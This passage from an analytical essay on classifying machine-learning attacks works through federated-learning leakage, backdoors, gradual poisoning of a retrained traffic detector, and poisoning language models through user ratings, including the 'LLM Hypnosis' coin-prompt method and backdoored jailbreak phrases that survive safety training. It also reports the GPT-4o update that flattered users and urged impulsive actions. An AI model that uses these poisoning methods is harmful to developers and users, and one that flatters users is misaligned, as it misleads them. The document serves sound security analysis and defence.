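(2e × age, 2e × admissions, 2e).

In one round, Clinic B uses a single patient, who is 52 and has had 3 earlier admissions. The model predicts 0.2, but she returns to hospital, which counts as 1. So e is −0.8, and Clinic B sends (−83.2, −4.8, −1.6). The server sends both clinics only the average of their two gradients. Clinic A doubles the average and subtracts its own gradient to get Clinic B's, then divides the first two numbers by the third. The results are 52 and 3, the patient's age and number of earlier admissions.

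Real updates usually combine records from many participants, and most models are far more complicated, so an attacker can't normally read off a record like this. He may still learn something about the data as a whole, such as the share of records with a sensitive characteristic. This is called property inference, and Vassilev and colleagues list federated learning among the settings where researchers have demonstrated it.

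Clinic A's attack is exploratory, even though its data helped shape the model. Clinic A sent the same honest update it would have sent with no interest in Clinic B's patients, so the snooping had no influence on learning. A definition based on capability might misclassify the attack as causative, because Clinic A could have influenced the training.

The attack would become causative if Clinic A sent false updates to learn more. This might well be worth the effort, since Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies in which poisoning made property inference more effective.

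Neither stage-based scheme handles the honest-but-curious clinic well. Vassilev and colleagues limit their discussion of privacy to what an attacker can learn after deployment. Papernot and colleagues set aside privacy during training as a traditional problem of access control, or who may see the data. That is reasonable if the danger is a thief who copies a database, but Clinic A was entitled to everything it saw.

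They do include one attack in the training phase that changes nothing. An attacker who can read some of the training data may use it to build a substitute model and test inputs there before sending them to the real one. This attack also belongs in the bottom left cell, though if the attacker broke into a computer to get the data, the Berkeley group would call that part an intrusion.

### Planted in training, triggered in use

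A backdoor is a hidden flaw that an attacker plants in a model and later activates with a trigger. Vassilev and colleagues credit the first backdoor poisoning attack to Gu and colleagues, who in 2017 added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training images and relabeled those images as a class of their choice. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class and then misclassified any image containing the patch.

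A car park has a camera and a barrier that should open for delivery vans but not for private cars. An attacker slips 100 photographs of private cars into the training data, each with a yellow sticker on the windscreen and the label "van". Once the system is running, 50 of his customers drive up in private cars. If the cars have no stickers, the barrier stays shut, even though the model is poisoned. If they have stickers but the model was trained on clean data, the barrier also stays shut, because nothing in that data links stickers to vans. If the attacker has poisoned the data and the cars have stickers, all 50 get in.

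If each car that gets in counts as a loss of 1, either half of the attack alone causes no loss, and the two together cause a loss of 50. This also makes the backdoor hard to notice, because the operator could test the model on thousands of ordinary photographs and find nothing wrong.

The causative game treats this as one attack with two moves. The attacker's A_T puts the mislabeled photographs into the training source, the learner produces f from them, and his A_E adds stickers to the cars that f will classify. A classification by stage alone would list the photographs and the stickers separately, although neither would work as an attack without the other. Vassilev and colleagues classify backdoors as poisoning, which belongs to training, and note under the attacker's capabilities that he must also control the testing data. Their taxonomy therefore covers both moves, but only by using a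 dimension other than stage.

They add that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and deployment data. That seems too strong, since the red herring attack on Polygraph also requires both. Targeted poisoning requires control of only the training data, since an attacker who has trained a model to misjudge a particular photograph doesn't need to alter the photograph.

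Years can pass between planting a backdoor in a model and triggering it. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in a ready-made language model survived later fine-tuning and even additional safety training. An attacker who poisons the human feedback used in training may also be able to turn a word or phrase into a universal jailbreak, which makes the model ignore its restrictions whenever anyone types it. A stranger who finds the phrase on a forum has not influenced what the model learned, so their use of it is exploratory.

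In federated learning, most backdoors fade from the shared model if the participants who planted them stop contributing regularly, because other participants' updates gradually overwrite the backdoors.

Defenders can look for a backdoor by screening the training data, although Vassilev and colleagues warn that this works less well when the attacker has poisoned only a small share of the data. They can also examine the finished model and try to reconstruct the trigger, which is easiest if it is a fixed pattern like the yellow sticker. Another technique, poison forensics, starts with an attack noticed in deployment and traces it back to the training examples that made it possible.

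## What happens when a deployed system is retrained on what it receives?

Tracing an attack back to its training data is harder when a system has retrained many times on material it received in service. The Berkeley group worked on such systems from the start. In 2005 Blaine Nelson and several colleagues built an email virus detector that learned what users' normal outgoing mail looked like. In *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), Nelson recalls that they never considered that malicious messages might contaminate the training data, and that this oversight led to his first project on attacks against learners.

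Huang and colleagues later described periodic retraining as typical of spam filters, virus detectors and network intrusion detectors. They also called it perhaps the least understood part of learning in the presence of an adversary.

### A traffic detector that retrains every week

The group's most detailed study of repeated retraining examined a detector for Abilene, a US backbone network with 12 main nodes. The detector, which Lakhina, Crovella and Diot introduced in 2004, is meant to spot denial-of-service attacks as they cross the backbone. In such an attack, someone sends a victim so much traffic that it can no longer serve anyone else.

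In each time slot it measures the volume of traffic on 54 links. These volumes tend to rise and fall together, so most of the variation follows a few patterns. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the measurements vary most, and on Abilene four directions captured most of the variation. The detector subtracts the part of a new measurement that these directions explain. It raises an alarm if the remainder r is too large:

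‖r‖² > Q,

where Q is a threshold that depends on how much ordinary traffic departs from the patterns.

In a hypothetical network with two links, both links normally carry the same amount of traffic, either 10, 20 or 30 units. On a graph with one link on each axis, these measurements lie on a diagonal line. A flood then adds 20 units to the first link when both would have carried 20. The new point, (40, 20), is about 14 units from the line, so a detector that raises an alarm at any distance over 5 catches the flood.

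The attacker can prepare for the flood by sending extra traffic, called chaff, along the same route while the detector collects training data. Say he adds nothing to the first link when it carries 10 units, 10 when it carries 20, and 20 when it carries 30. The training points are now (10, 10), (30, 20) and (50, 30), which lie on a flatter line. The flood at (40, 20) is only 4.5 units from this line, so the detector lets it through.

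Nelson assumed that the attacker controlled one entry point to the network and could add traffic there but not delay or remove anyone else's. The most effective realistic scheme resembled the one in the example, with more chaff when the link was already busy:

chaff = (x − α)^θ if x is greater than α, and otherwise 0.

Here x is the current traffic on the link, α is usually its average, and θ sets the strength of the attack. Without chaff, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. When an attacker who knew only the traffic on his own link added enough chaff to raise average traffic on the affected links by 10% for one training week, the detector missed 28%. Knowing the traffic on every link, including future traffic, could have raised this to 38%, a surprisingly small increase.

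### The Boiling Frog attack

The attack on the two-link network has a problem if last week's detector screens this week's training data. The chaff at (50, 30) is 14 units from the original line, as far away as the flood itself, so the detector would flag it and leave it out of the next training set.

A patient attacker can start with less. If he adds at most 7 units in the first week, his chaff stays just inside the threshold of 5. The detector trains on it and the line tilts slightly, which makes room for more chaff the following week:

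| Week | Most chaff added at once | Distance of the planned flood from the line after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 7 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 15 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 25 | 3.0 |

After three weeks the attacker can send his flood. At no point did the detector accept anything that broke its current rule.

The Boiling Frog attack is named after the folk tale about a frog that stays in slowly heated water. In Nelson's version, each week's detector trains on the previous week's traffic, minus every time slot that its predecessor flagged as anomalous. The attacker starts by adding a little extra traffic, called chaff, and increases the amount by a fixed factor each week.

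Nelson tried weekly growth factors of 1.01, 1.02, 1.05 and 1.15. At 1.15, the share of floods that the detector missed rose from 3.67% to more than 70% in three weeks. At 1.05 it reached 50% in the same time, and at 1.02 it passed 50% within ten weeks. The 1.15 schedule was also more conspicuous, because the detector at first rejected a fairly large share of the chaff, compared with only about 5% under the three slower schedules. After about a month, the poisoning had damaged the detector so much that it rejected no more chaff under the 1.15 schedule than under the slower ones.

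Nelson contrasts the 5% schedule with an attack limited to one training week, which needs to raise traffic by about 18% to make the detector miss half the floods. If traffic grows by 5% every week, it is about 16% higher after three weeks, so the total increases are similar. The attacker's main gain from the 5% schedule is that no single week shows a large jump.

These multi-week results come from simulated traffic. Nelson had six months of real Abilene measurements, but they changed so much from week to week that the detector often performed badly even without an attack. He argues that stable simulated traffic is the easiest case for the detector, so failure there is a bad sign for harder cases. That is reasonable, but I would not expect the number of weeks to carry over to a real network.

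The group also tested a defence called Antidote. Ordinary PCA finds directions with high variance, and a few extreme measurements can greatly change the variance. Antidote uses a measure of spread that is less sensitive to extremes, and a different alarm threshold. Against the 1.01 and 1.02 schedules, it still missed fewer than 20% of floods after ten weeks. Against the two faster schedules, its misses peaked after a few weeks and then fell, because it rejected more of the chaff as the amounts grew.

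Some ordinary precautions work less well against a gradual attack. Comparing each new classifier with its predecessor, as Bursztein advises, could miss the Boiling Frog attack, since two consecutive detectors differ only slightly. Barreno and colleagues suggested in 2006 that operators test a retrained system on a special set of known intrusions. A set that stays the same from week to week can reveal damage that has built up over months, but only if it includes something like the flood the attacker is planning.

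### What does it cost to move an average?

Nelson's first project used a much simpler detector, and the effort needed to attack it is easy to calculate. The detector treats each event as a point in space and takes the mean of the N points in its training data. It accepts a new point within a fixed distance R of the mean and adds it to the training data. It discards any other point as an anomaly. To get a malicious point outside this boundary accepted, the attacker has to move the mean towards it by some distance D.

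His best strategy is to place each attack point exactly on the boundary, in the direction of his target. The detector would reject a point farther out, and a point closer in would move the mean less. If the training data contain n points, one more point at distance R moves the mean by R/(n + 1). After k attack points, the mean has moved by

R × (1/(N + 1) + 1/(N + 2) + … + 1/(N + k)) ≈ R ln((N + k)/N).

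Setting this equal to D and solving for k gives

k ≈ N(e^(D/R) − 1).

The number of points grows exponentially with the distance, because every attack point joins the training data and makes the mean harder to move. A detector that gives each new point a constant weight of 1/N has no such protection. Each attack point moves its mean by R/N, so the attacker needs only ND/R points. For N = 1,000, the two detectors compare as follows:

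| Distance moved | Points needed if the detector keeps all data | Points needed at a constant weight of 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| R | about 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 2R | about 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 3R | about 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5R | about 147,400 | 5,000 |

The formula for the first detector matches the lower bound that Barreno and colleagues published in 2006, so even a perfectly informed attacker needs at least that many points. Their bound for a detector that starts with no data is only e^(D/R − 1), or about 7.4 points for a distance of 3R, and 11 well-placed points are enough in that model. Most of the protection therefore comes from the clean data that the detector collected before the attack.

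The calculation assumes that the detector retrains after every point. If it retrains only T times during the attack, Nelson's bound becomes

k ≥ N((1 − D/(RT))^(−T) − 1).

To move the mean by 3R in four retrainings, the attacker has to quadruple the training set each time, which takes 255,000 points. With ten retrainings he needs about 34,400, and with 52 about 21,000. He can't do it in three, because each retraining moves the mean by less than R. As in the Boiling Frog attack, he needs fewer points if he spreads the attack over a longer time or if the operator retrains more often.

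Other assumptions favour the attacker. He knows the mean at every step, can place his points exactly where he wants them, and supplies all the new data once the attack begins. In practice, legitimate points would keep arriving and pull the mean back.

The attacker would also have trouble hiding a 3R shift in the mean. If all legitimate points lie within R of the original mean, each is at least 2R from the new one, so the detector would reject them all and an operator would surely notice.

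### Forgetting and security

Keeping all data makes a detector hard to poison, but it also makes the detector just as slow to follow legitimate changes in the data, which is a reason to discard old points. Once the detector has trained on a million points, a thousand new ones on the boundary move its mean by only about a thousandth of R, whether they come from an attacker or from customers with new habits.

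Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied detectors that hold a fixed number of points, n. When a new point arrives, the detector might discard the oldest point, a random one, or the one nearest to the new point. It might also subtract the current mean, which gives each new point a constant weight. Under the constant-weight rule, i attack points move the center a distance of exactly iR/n. Under random removal, they move it the same distance on average.

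Kloft and Laskov simulated the rule of discarding the nearest point, using 100 stored points and 500 attack points. The mean moved in proportion to the number of attack points, and it moved faster when the data had more dimensions. In high dimensions the rule was even less secure than the constant-weight rule, although it seems safer because it preserves variety in the training data.

A larger n slows the attack but also slows adaptation. Limiting the attacker's share of the data works better. Suppose that a fraction ν of new points comes from the attacker, while the rest are legitimate and centred on the original mean. If each point has weight 1/n and the mean has moved by D, an attack point pushes it forward by R/n and a legitimate point pulls it back by D/n on average. The two forces balance when νR = (1 − ν)D, or

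D = νR/(1 − ν).

An attacker who supplies 10% of the data can move the mean by only about R/9 on average, however long the attack lasts. To move it by 3R, he would need to supply 75%. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) calls a defence strong if no number of altered examples can achieve the attacker's goal. By that standard, limiting the attacker's share is a strong defence against a large shift in the mean, but keeping all the data is not, because the attacker can always succeed with enough points.

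The balance depends on the detector accepting every legitimate point, however far the mean has moved, an assumption Kloft and Laskov call artificial. Any legitimate points it rejects no longer pull the mean back. They therefore consider a second limit, under which the operator stops the learning when false alarms become too frequent. They report that both limits greatly reduce the attacker's progress.

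Discarding old data does not always remove an old attack. Huang and colleagues note that a past model can influence its successors even when none of its training data remain. The weekly traffic detector, for example, trained only on the latest week's data, but the Boiling Frog attack still built up over many weeks because each detector determined which data trained the next.

One could also use a detector with a long memory and one with a short memory as experts in the Berkeley group's game for learners that update continually. Nelson explains that, with a suitable rule for adjusting the experts' weights, the combination does almost as well over time as the best single expert. But the rule needs the correct answer after each round, which the operator of an intrusion detector may not have. The combination also doesn't help much if the same attack fools every expert.

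### Poisoning a stream of examples

The order of the data matters for any learner that updates as they arrive. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied this for classifiers that use online gradient descent. After each example, the classifier adjusts its weights w to reduce its error on that example:

new w = old w − η × gradient.

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The attacker may alter up to K examples in the stream.

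Wang and Chaudhuri distinguish two settings for causative attacks, in which the attacker has different goals. In the "semi-online" setting, the victim uses the classifier only after training, as when a company trains a spam filter on a stream of mail and then ships it, so the attacker cares only about the classifier at the end of the stream. In the "fully online" setting, the victim uses the classifier while training it, so the attacker wants to cause as much total error as possible over the whole stream.

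The experiments used streams of 400 examples from four datasets, including one of spam. When the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, the best examples to alter depended on the attacker's goal. An attacker who cared only about the final classifier did best to alter examples near the end, because little data followed that could undo the damage. An attacker who wanted errors throughout the stream mostly altered examples near the beginning, so that the damage would last longer.

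When the learning rate fell quickly, the attacks concentrated on the beginning of the stream in both settings. The rate was inversely proportional to an example's position in the stream, so the step size for the first example was 400 times that for the last. Wang and Chaudhuri found learners with such rates especially vulnerable, and suggest this is because they depend so heavily on a few early examples.

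This differs from the result for the moving average, where giving later points less weight was safer because the average started with 1,000 clean points and the attacker arrived late. A learner that changes little after its early data preserves any poison in them. How much a system should forget therefore depends partly on whether its older data are more trustworthy than its newer data.

Wang and Chaudhuri assume a powerful attacker who knows the whole stream in advance and can rewrite the examples he chooses. Kloft and Laskov's attacker can only add new points, which is closer to what a spammer can do. Wang and Chaudhuri recommend methods in which no classifier depends heavily on a few examples, such as averaging the weights from the second half of the stream so far, but they did not test this.

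### Is each retraining a new training stage?

The Boiling Frog attack is causative because it works through the training data. Its influence label is the same in the first week and the twentieth, and would stay the same if the operator retrained daily instead of weekly.

Retraining makes one case awkward to label. Suppose the watch seller's "timepiece" email gets past a filter that trains on everything it accepts. The filter then treats his email as an example of legitimate mail, which may make his next one slightly easier to deliver. The first email is still an exploratory attack because it got past the filter as it was, and its effect on learning was only a side effect. If he sends a series of emails so that each one prepares the filter for the next, the series is causative.

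Whether the Boiling Frog attack happens during training or deployment depends on what counts as training. If training ends when the operator first switches the detector on, all the chaff arrives during deployment. Kloft and Laskov seem to use the terms this way. They say that attacks during training are causative, but attacks during deployment can be either causative or exploratory. On this view, an operator who knows that the chaff arrived during deployment cannot tell from that whether the detector has learned from it.

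Defenders of the stage view can reasonably reply that each retraining is a new training stage, much as the NIST report treats industrial detectors. This is the right way to treat the Boiling Frog attack, and numbering the stages also shows when the attack began, which the word "causative" does not. An operator who finds that the first chaff entered in the sixth round of training can go back to the detector from the fifth.

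The same chaff is also an input that the current detector has to classify, so it belongs to both the deployment of this week's detector and the training of next week's. To assign the attack to one stage, the operator has to determine whether it works by changing what the next detector learns, which is the same question that defines the influence axis. If the learner updates after every example, each example begins a new training stage, and the operator can tell almost nothing about an attack's type from when it occurred.

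## How should attacks through user feedback be classified?

The developer of a chat assistant usually has more control over its training data than the operator of a detector that trains on whatever its predecessor accepted. The developer can delete a conversation, keep it for months, or train on it with a label the user never gave. Anyone who attacks the next version of the assistant through user feedback therefore depends on decisions he can't see, which raises the question of whether the type of attack also depends on them.

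### From a conversation to the next model

Suppose a hotel owner wants a popular assistant to tell people that his hotel has a private beach, which it doesn't. He asks about the hotel, gets the assistant to mention the beach, and gives that reply a thumbs-up. His rating can reach other users only through several further steps:

| Step | What the hotel owner controls | What the developer decides |
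|---|---|---|
| Conversation | His prompts and, indirectly, the replies | How many messages he may send |
| Rating or log | His thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Whether to keep the conversation |
| Selection | How ordinary his conversations look, and how many accounts he uses | Which conversations to train on |
| Labelling | Nothing beyond his rating | Whether to accept, check or replace his rating |
| Training | Nothing | The training method and the mix of data |
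| Release | Perhaps a few votes in a trial | Whether the new model replaces the old one |

The SpamBayes attackers wrote their own emails but could not choose the labels, whereas the hotel owner supplies the label for text the model writes.

An attacker may not need a rating button. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), researchers used a language model to read whole conversations and pick out the feedback in them. A developer who did the same might count an attacker's message, "Thanks, the private beach was just what I needed to know", as a good rating.

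At the selection step, the attacker has to make his conversations effective but inconspicuous. People who plant text on websites for developers to collect have the same problem. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) traces such text through the filtering that determines what enters a training corpus. Text formatted as a labeled exchange between a user and an assistant was effective but easy to filter out. Without labels, the text had little or no effect at the largest scales.

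OpenAI has described a case in which user ratings helped make a model worse without an attacker. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal scores the model's replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the flattery. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

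Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's prepared tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company finished the rollout on April 25 and began to withdraw the update three days later. A poisoned model could presumably get through these checks in the same way.

OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when it tests a new model on a few users, so these votes can also affect which model everyone gets, even if nobody trains on them. On the narrow reading, a dishonest vote in such a trial is causative only if it also becomes training data.

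The whole process can be fast. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, says it produces a new version of its Composer model every five hours. According to a Daily Dose of DS course on reinforcement learning, the company turns users' behaviour into rewards, for instance by checking whether they kept a suggested edit or sent a dissatisfied follow-up. It then updates the model's weights, tests the new version and deploys it. For its autocomplete model, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next training step.

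### Why a minor user can have a major share

An attacker who rates every reply gains influence because many people never rate any. In a hypothetical example, ordinary users have 100,000 conversations and rate 5% of them, while the hotel owner has 200 and rates them all. He accounts for 0.2% of all conversations (200 of 100,200), but 3.8% of the training data (200 of 5,200) if the developer trains only on rated conversations.

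More generally, if ordinary users have n conversations and rate a fraction q of them, an attacker who rates all a of his own has a share of

a / (a + qn).

As long as this share is small, selection multiplies the attacker's presence by roughly 1/q, which is 20 in the example. If ordinary users rated only 1% of their conversations, the hotel owner would account for 200 of 1,200 ratings, or about 17%.

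Even that may understate his influence. If only three other people rated an answer about his hotel, he supplied 200 of the 203 ratings on that subject. Similarly, rare words were the easiest to poison in SpamBayes because their scores were based on few earlier emails.

The developer can reduce the hotel owner's share by limiting each account's contribution, as Bursztein advises. With a limit of five ratings per account, the owner's share falls to about 0.1%, and he would need 40 accounts to get all 200 ratings accepted.

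### Teaching a model about an imaginary animal

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether someone with no special access could plant a false claim this way. The attacker can write prompts and rate the replies, like any other user, but can't edit the replies. *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) had already explored poisoning through user-supplied prompts.

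The attacker tells the model to flip a coin and answer with one of two sentences, one of which contains a false claim. He votes the answer up if it is the false sentence and can vote it down if it is the harmless one. In one test, the false claim was that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle.

Hilel and colleagues then trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a fairly small language model, on 2,000 rated replies. The attacker supplied 200 of these, and the rest came from a public dataset that stood in for ordinary users' feedback. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), adjusts the model to reduce the average of

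loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z)).

Here f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and r is the natural logarithm of the reply's new probability divided by its old one. The baseline z measures how far the model has moved overall, β was 0.1, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If z is 0 and training doubles a reply's probability, r is about 0.69. The loss then falls from 0.5 to about 0.48 for a thumbs-up and rises to about 0.52 for a thumbs-down. Training therefore makes popular replies more likely.

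This also explains why the prompt has the model flip a coin. Training could not make the false sentence more likely if the prompt already produced it every time, and the attacker would have few chances to upvote it if the model almost never gave it.

To measure success, Hilel and colleagues gave the model questions with two possible answers and counted how often it assigned the false one the higher probability:

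| False claim | Attacker's part of the training data | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary animal, coin prompt alone | 200 of 2,000 | 5% | 51% |
| Imaginary animal, coin prompt plus the question | 200 of 2,000 | 5% | 65% |
| Financial news, less ordinary data | 1,000 of 3,000 | 27% | 85% |
| Financial news, more ordinary data | 1,000 of 11,000 | 32% | 73% |
| Insecure computer code | 2,000 of 5,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

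Adding the question "What is Wag?" to the coin prompt helped, probably because it made the training example look more like what a later user would ask. An attacker who could write the model's replies himself did much better, at 97%.

The percentages are less alarming than they look. A model with no preference between two answers would choose the false one about half the time, so a score of 51% suggests that the attack removed the model's preference for the true answer without creating a strong preference for the false one. The test also doesn't show whether the model would make the false claim without being given answers to choose from. A later version of the paper adds open-ended questions and uses GPT-4o to grade the answers. Hilel and colleagues write that a few hundred poisoned ratings are enough to make a model produce insecure code, but the result in the table took 2,000.

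Adding ordinary data did little to weaken the attack on financial news. However, the data came from a dataset Zephyr had already trained on, so Hilel and colleagues expected it to have little effect on the model. New feedback from real users might weaken the attack more, especially if some of it concerned the same subject.

More worryingly, the model's score on a short test of general knowledge stayed at about 60%, so a developer who checked only for a drop in general ability would have noticed nothing.

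The experiment starts with the poisoned ratings already in the training set, so it does not test whether they would survive selection and labelling at a real company. Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model and a handful of claims, and that commercial developers may already filter out such attacks. A later version of *LLM Hypnosis*, which Hilel and Bhagwat presented as a workshop poster, reports that the effect persists under a second training method, direct preference optimization. The group also contacted major developers, but no public response from them seems to have appeared, nor has any independent replication.

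### The developer's later choice

The hotel owner's attack is causative if the developer trains on his 200 conversations, because they then influence learning, and exploratory if the developer deletes them. His messages and clicks are the same either way, so the class of his attack may depend on a decision the developer makes months later.

In 2010, Barreno and colleagues wrote that the main obstacle to making a spam filter block legitimate mail is getting it to train on the attack messages. They considered this realistic in many cases, because filters often train on all available mail. If a developer trains on only a small selection of its conversations, it is far less certain that an attacker's will be included.

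An attacker who never thinks about training is harder to classify. For example, in March a schoolboy jailbreaks an assistant into writing a convincing doctor's note by claiming that he needs it for a play. He gives the reply a thumbs-up because he is pleased with it, and the developer logs the conversation. In June, the developer might delete the log, train a model on the reply as a good answer, or use the conversation to teach the next model to refuse such requests.

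Under Barreno and colleagues' capability wording, the schoolboy's jailbreak is causative whatever happens in June, if the developer trains on users' conversations. The developer can apply this wording before anyone attacks, which makes it a cautious way to plan defences. But it makes every attack by such a user causative, even if he only wants a doctor's note, and leaves almost nothing in the exploratory category.

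Capability also depends on the developer's policy. If the schoolboy has opted out of having his chats used for training, he lacks the capability. If the company later changed its terms to cover old conversations, he would gain it, perhaps long after he had forgotten about the note.

If we classify by intent, his attack is exploratory in all three outcomes, because he wanted only the note. One advantage is that nothing the developer does in June can change the label. However, Barreno and colleagues in the Berkeley group, which defined the axis, use the attacker's intention to separate targeted from indiscriminate attacks, and capability to separate causative from exploratory ones.

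The games partly support classifying attacks by intent, because only a causative attacker chooses A_T, a procedure for manipulating the training data, and the schoolboy never chose one. But in the 2010 version of the exploratory game, the training data come from a source the attacker does not control, and some of the data here came from the schoolboy, so neither game quite describes someone who poisons the data by accident.

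Intent is hard to use in practice because a developer can't reliably infer it from a log. The coin prompt is unusual enough to reveal its author's intent, but a thumbs-up on a forbidden answer could be gratitude or an attempt to teach the next model to give more such answers. Intent also makes no difference to the repair. No attacker caused OpenAI's flattering update, but the company still had to go back to an earlier model.

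Huang and colleagues define causative attacks as those that "alter the training process through influence over the training data", which suggests classifying an attack by its effect. The jailbreak is then exploratory if the developer deletes the log and causative if the developer trains on the reply. This approach is closest to the literal definition, and it directs attention to the model that needs repair.

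The developer could check for an effect by training one model with the suspicious conversations and another without them, then comparing the two. The RONI method did something similar for individual emails. Each training run in *LLM Hypnosis* took less than an hour on a single processor, so the test is feasible for a small model, but retraining a very large one could be extremely expensive.

Classifying attacks by effect also gives an odd result if the developer uses the conversation to teach the next model to refuse. The jailbreak would count as causative because it influenced learning, even though the assistant became harder to fool. One could count only changes that harm the developer or its users, but then the label would depend on how well the developer used the data.

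Outsiders may be unable to tell what effect an attack had. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an example from 2016. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) says Microsoft shut Tay down after 16 hours for posting offensive tweets, blames its interactions with troll users, and discusses the case under data poisoning. But this doesn't show that Tay learned from those users. It could have repeated phrases on request, drawn on earlier messages in the same conversation, or retrained on what people sent it. Only retraining would make the attack causative on the narrow reading, and the public evidence does not seem to settle which happened.

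The three tests give these labels if the developer's policy allows it to train on users' conversations:

| What happened | By capability | By intent | By effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolboy's jailbreak, log deleted | Causative | Exploratory | Exploratory |
| Schoolboy's jailbreak, reply used in training | Causative | Exploratory | Causative |
| Hotel owner's campaign, log deleted | Causative | Causative | Exploratory |
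| Hotel owner's campaign, ratings used in training | Causative | Causative | Causative |

It seems best to name the attack by what the attacker intended and to record its effect separately. Under this rule, the doctor's note came from an exploratory attack that later contaminated the training data, much as the watch seller's "timepiece" email remained exploratory when the filter happened to train on it. The hotel owner's campaign is causative from the first click, and if the developer deletes his conversations, the attack has failed. The original definition requires an influence on learning, so it has no obvious place for a failed causative attack, but such an attack could be called an attempt, as with attempted burglary.

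The developer will sometimes have to guess what a user intended, but it can tell which conversations went into which model if it kept a record. It also needs that record to undo the damage.

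## What if a system learns from the same inputs it is judging?

In test-time adaptation, a deployed model updates itself on a batch of unlabelled inputs and then classifies that same batch. The model therefore learns from an input right away, whereas months may pass between a dishonest thumbs-up and the release of a model that has learned from it.

Developers use this technique when conditions differ from those in the training data. Suppose a service identifies road signs in photographs sent by many drivers. It learned from clear pictures, and now it is snowing. Nobody has labelled any snowy photographs, but the model can still use them to adjust to how the images have changed.

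If Xₜ is the current batch and θₜ stands for the model's weights and other settings before the batch arrives, the service does two things in order:

θₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ, Xₜ)

predictions = f(Xₜ; θₜ₊₁).

U is the update method, and the simplest kind changes only the model's normalisation. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them:

new z = (z − μ) / σ.

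The mean μ and standard deviation σ normally come from the training data and stay fixed after release. An adapting model recomputes them from the current batch. If snow raises all the values at some point in the network by 3, the recomputed mean also rises by 3, and subtracting it removes the effect of the snow.

Other methods also take a gradient step on part of the weights:

new θ = θ − η × gradient of L(Xₜ).

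There are no labels, so the loss L has to be computed from the model's own predictions. A common method called TENT uses entropy, −Σ p log p, which measures how undecided a prediction is. A prediction of 60% "stop" and 40% "yield" has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33. The step lowers entropy, so it makes the model more confident, but the loss doesn't measure whether the confident answer is right.

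### How one user's image affects another's

Take a single point in the network and a batch of 200 photographs. In 190 of them, from ordinary drivers, the values there have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An attacker supplies the other 10, or 5% of the batch, and makes each of them produce a value of 8. The batch now has

mean = 0.05 × 8 = 0.4

variance = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 64 − 0.4² = 3.99,

so its standard deviation is about 2.0. An ordinary photograph with a value of 1 would have kept that value without the attack. Now the layer turns it into (1 − 0.4) / 2.0 = 0.3.

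Suppose the next layer treats any value above 0.5 as evidence of red paint. If the ordinary values follow a bell curve, about 31% would normally exceed 0.5, but only 8% do after the attack. The service may then miss a stop sign in a photograph the attacker never touched. In a real network, this happens at many points in many layers, and the attacker can search for images whose combined effect produces the mistake he wants.

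Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, carried out such a search. They used standard collections of small pictures (CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C) and larger photographs (ImageNet-C), all with added noise, snow, fog or similar damage. In each trial they picked one image from a batch of 200 and a wrong label for it, then inserted malicious images to make the model give that label. The table shows how often they succeeded:

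| Images | Attacker's share of the batch | Model recomputes statistics only | Model also takes a gradient step (TENT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 5% | 26% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 10% | 55% | 46% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20% | 93% | 84% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 5% | 47% | 26% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10% | 94% | 73% |
| ImageNet-C | 2.5% | 81% | 76% |
| ImageNet-C | 5% | 99% | 99% |

In these trials the attacker designed the malicious images to disturb only the statistics, and in most cases the gradient step that followed undid little of the damage. A variant targeted the whole batch. With 10% malicious images, it raised the error rate on ordinary ImageNet-C photographs from 48% to 79% in the model that only recomputed its statistics.

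Wu and colleagues also tested defences. Starting from a model trained to withstand manipulated images helped a good deal against 8 malicious images, but 32 still succeeded in more than 70% of trials. Another defence mixed the batch's statistics with those from training, which the attacker can't change. In the road-sign example, suppose the training values also had mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the service gives them a weight of 60%. The mean is then 0.16 and the standard deviation about 1.5, so the ordinary value of 1 becomes 0.57 and still counts as red paint. On ImageNet-C, the two defences together held the attack's success rate to about 20% with 20 malicious images. Accuracy on damaged images began to fall only when the training statistics were weighted above 60%.

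### Did the early attacks assume too much?

The attacker in these experiments knew the model's current weights and could see everyone else's images in the batch. Wu and colleagues suggest that the attacker might be a malicious insider, and acknowledge that such information could be hard to get in practice. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that needs less access. It uses substitute models to make the poisoned inputs, and four adaptation methods were generally vulnerable to it. But in those experiments the attacker sent all the poisoned inputs before any ordinary user arrived.

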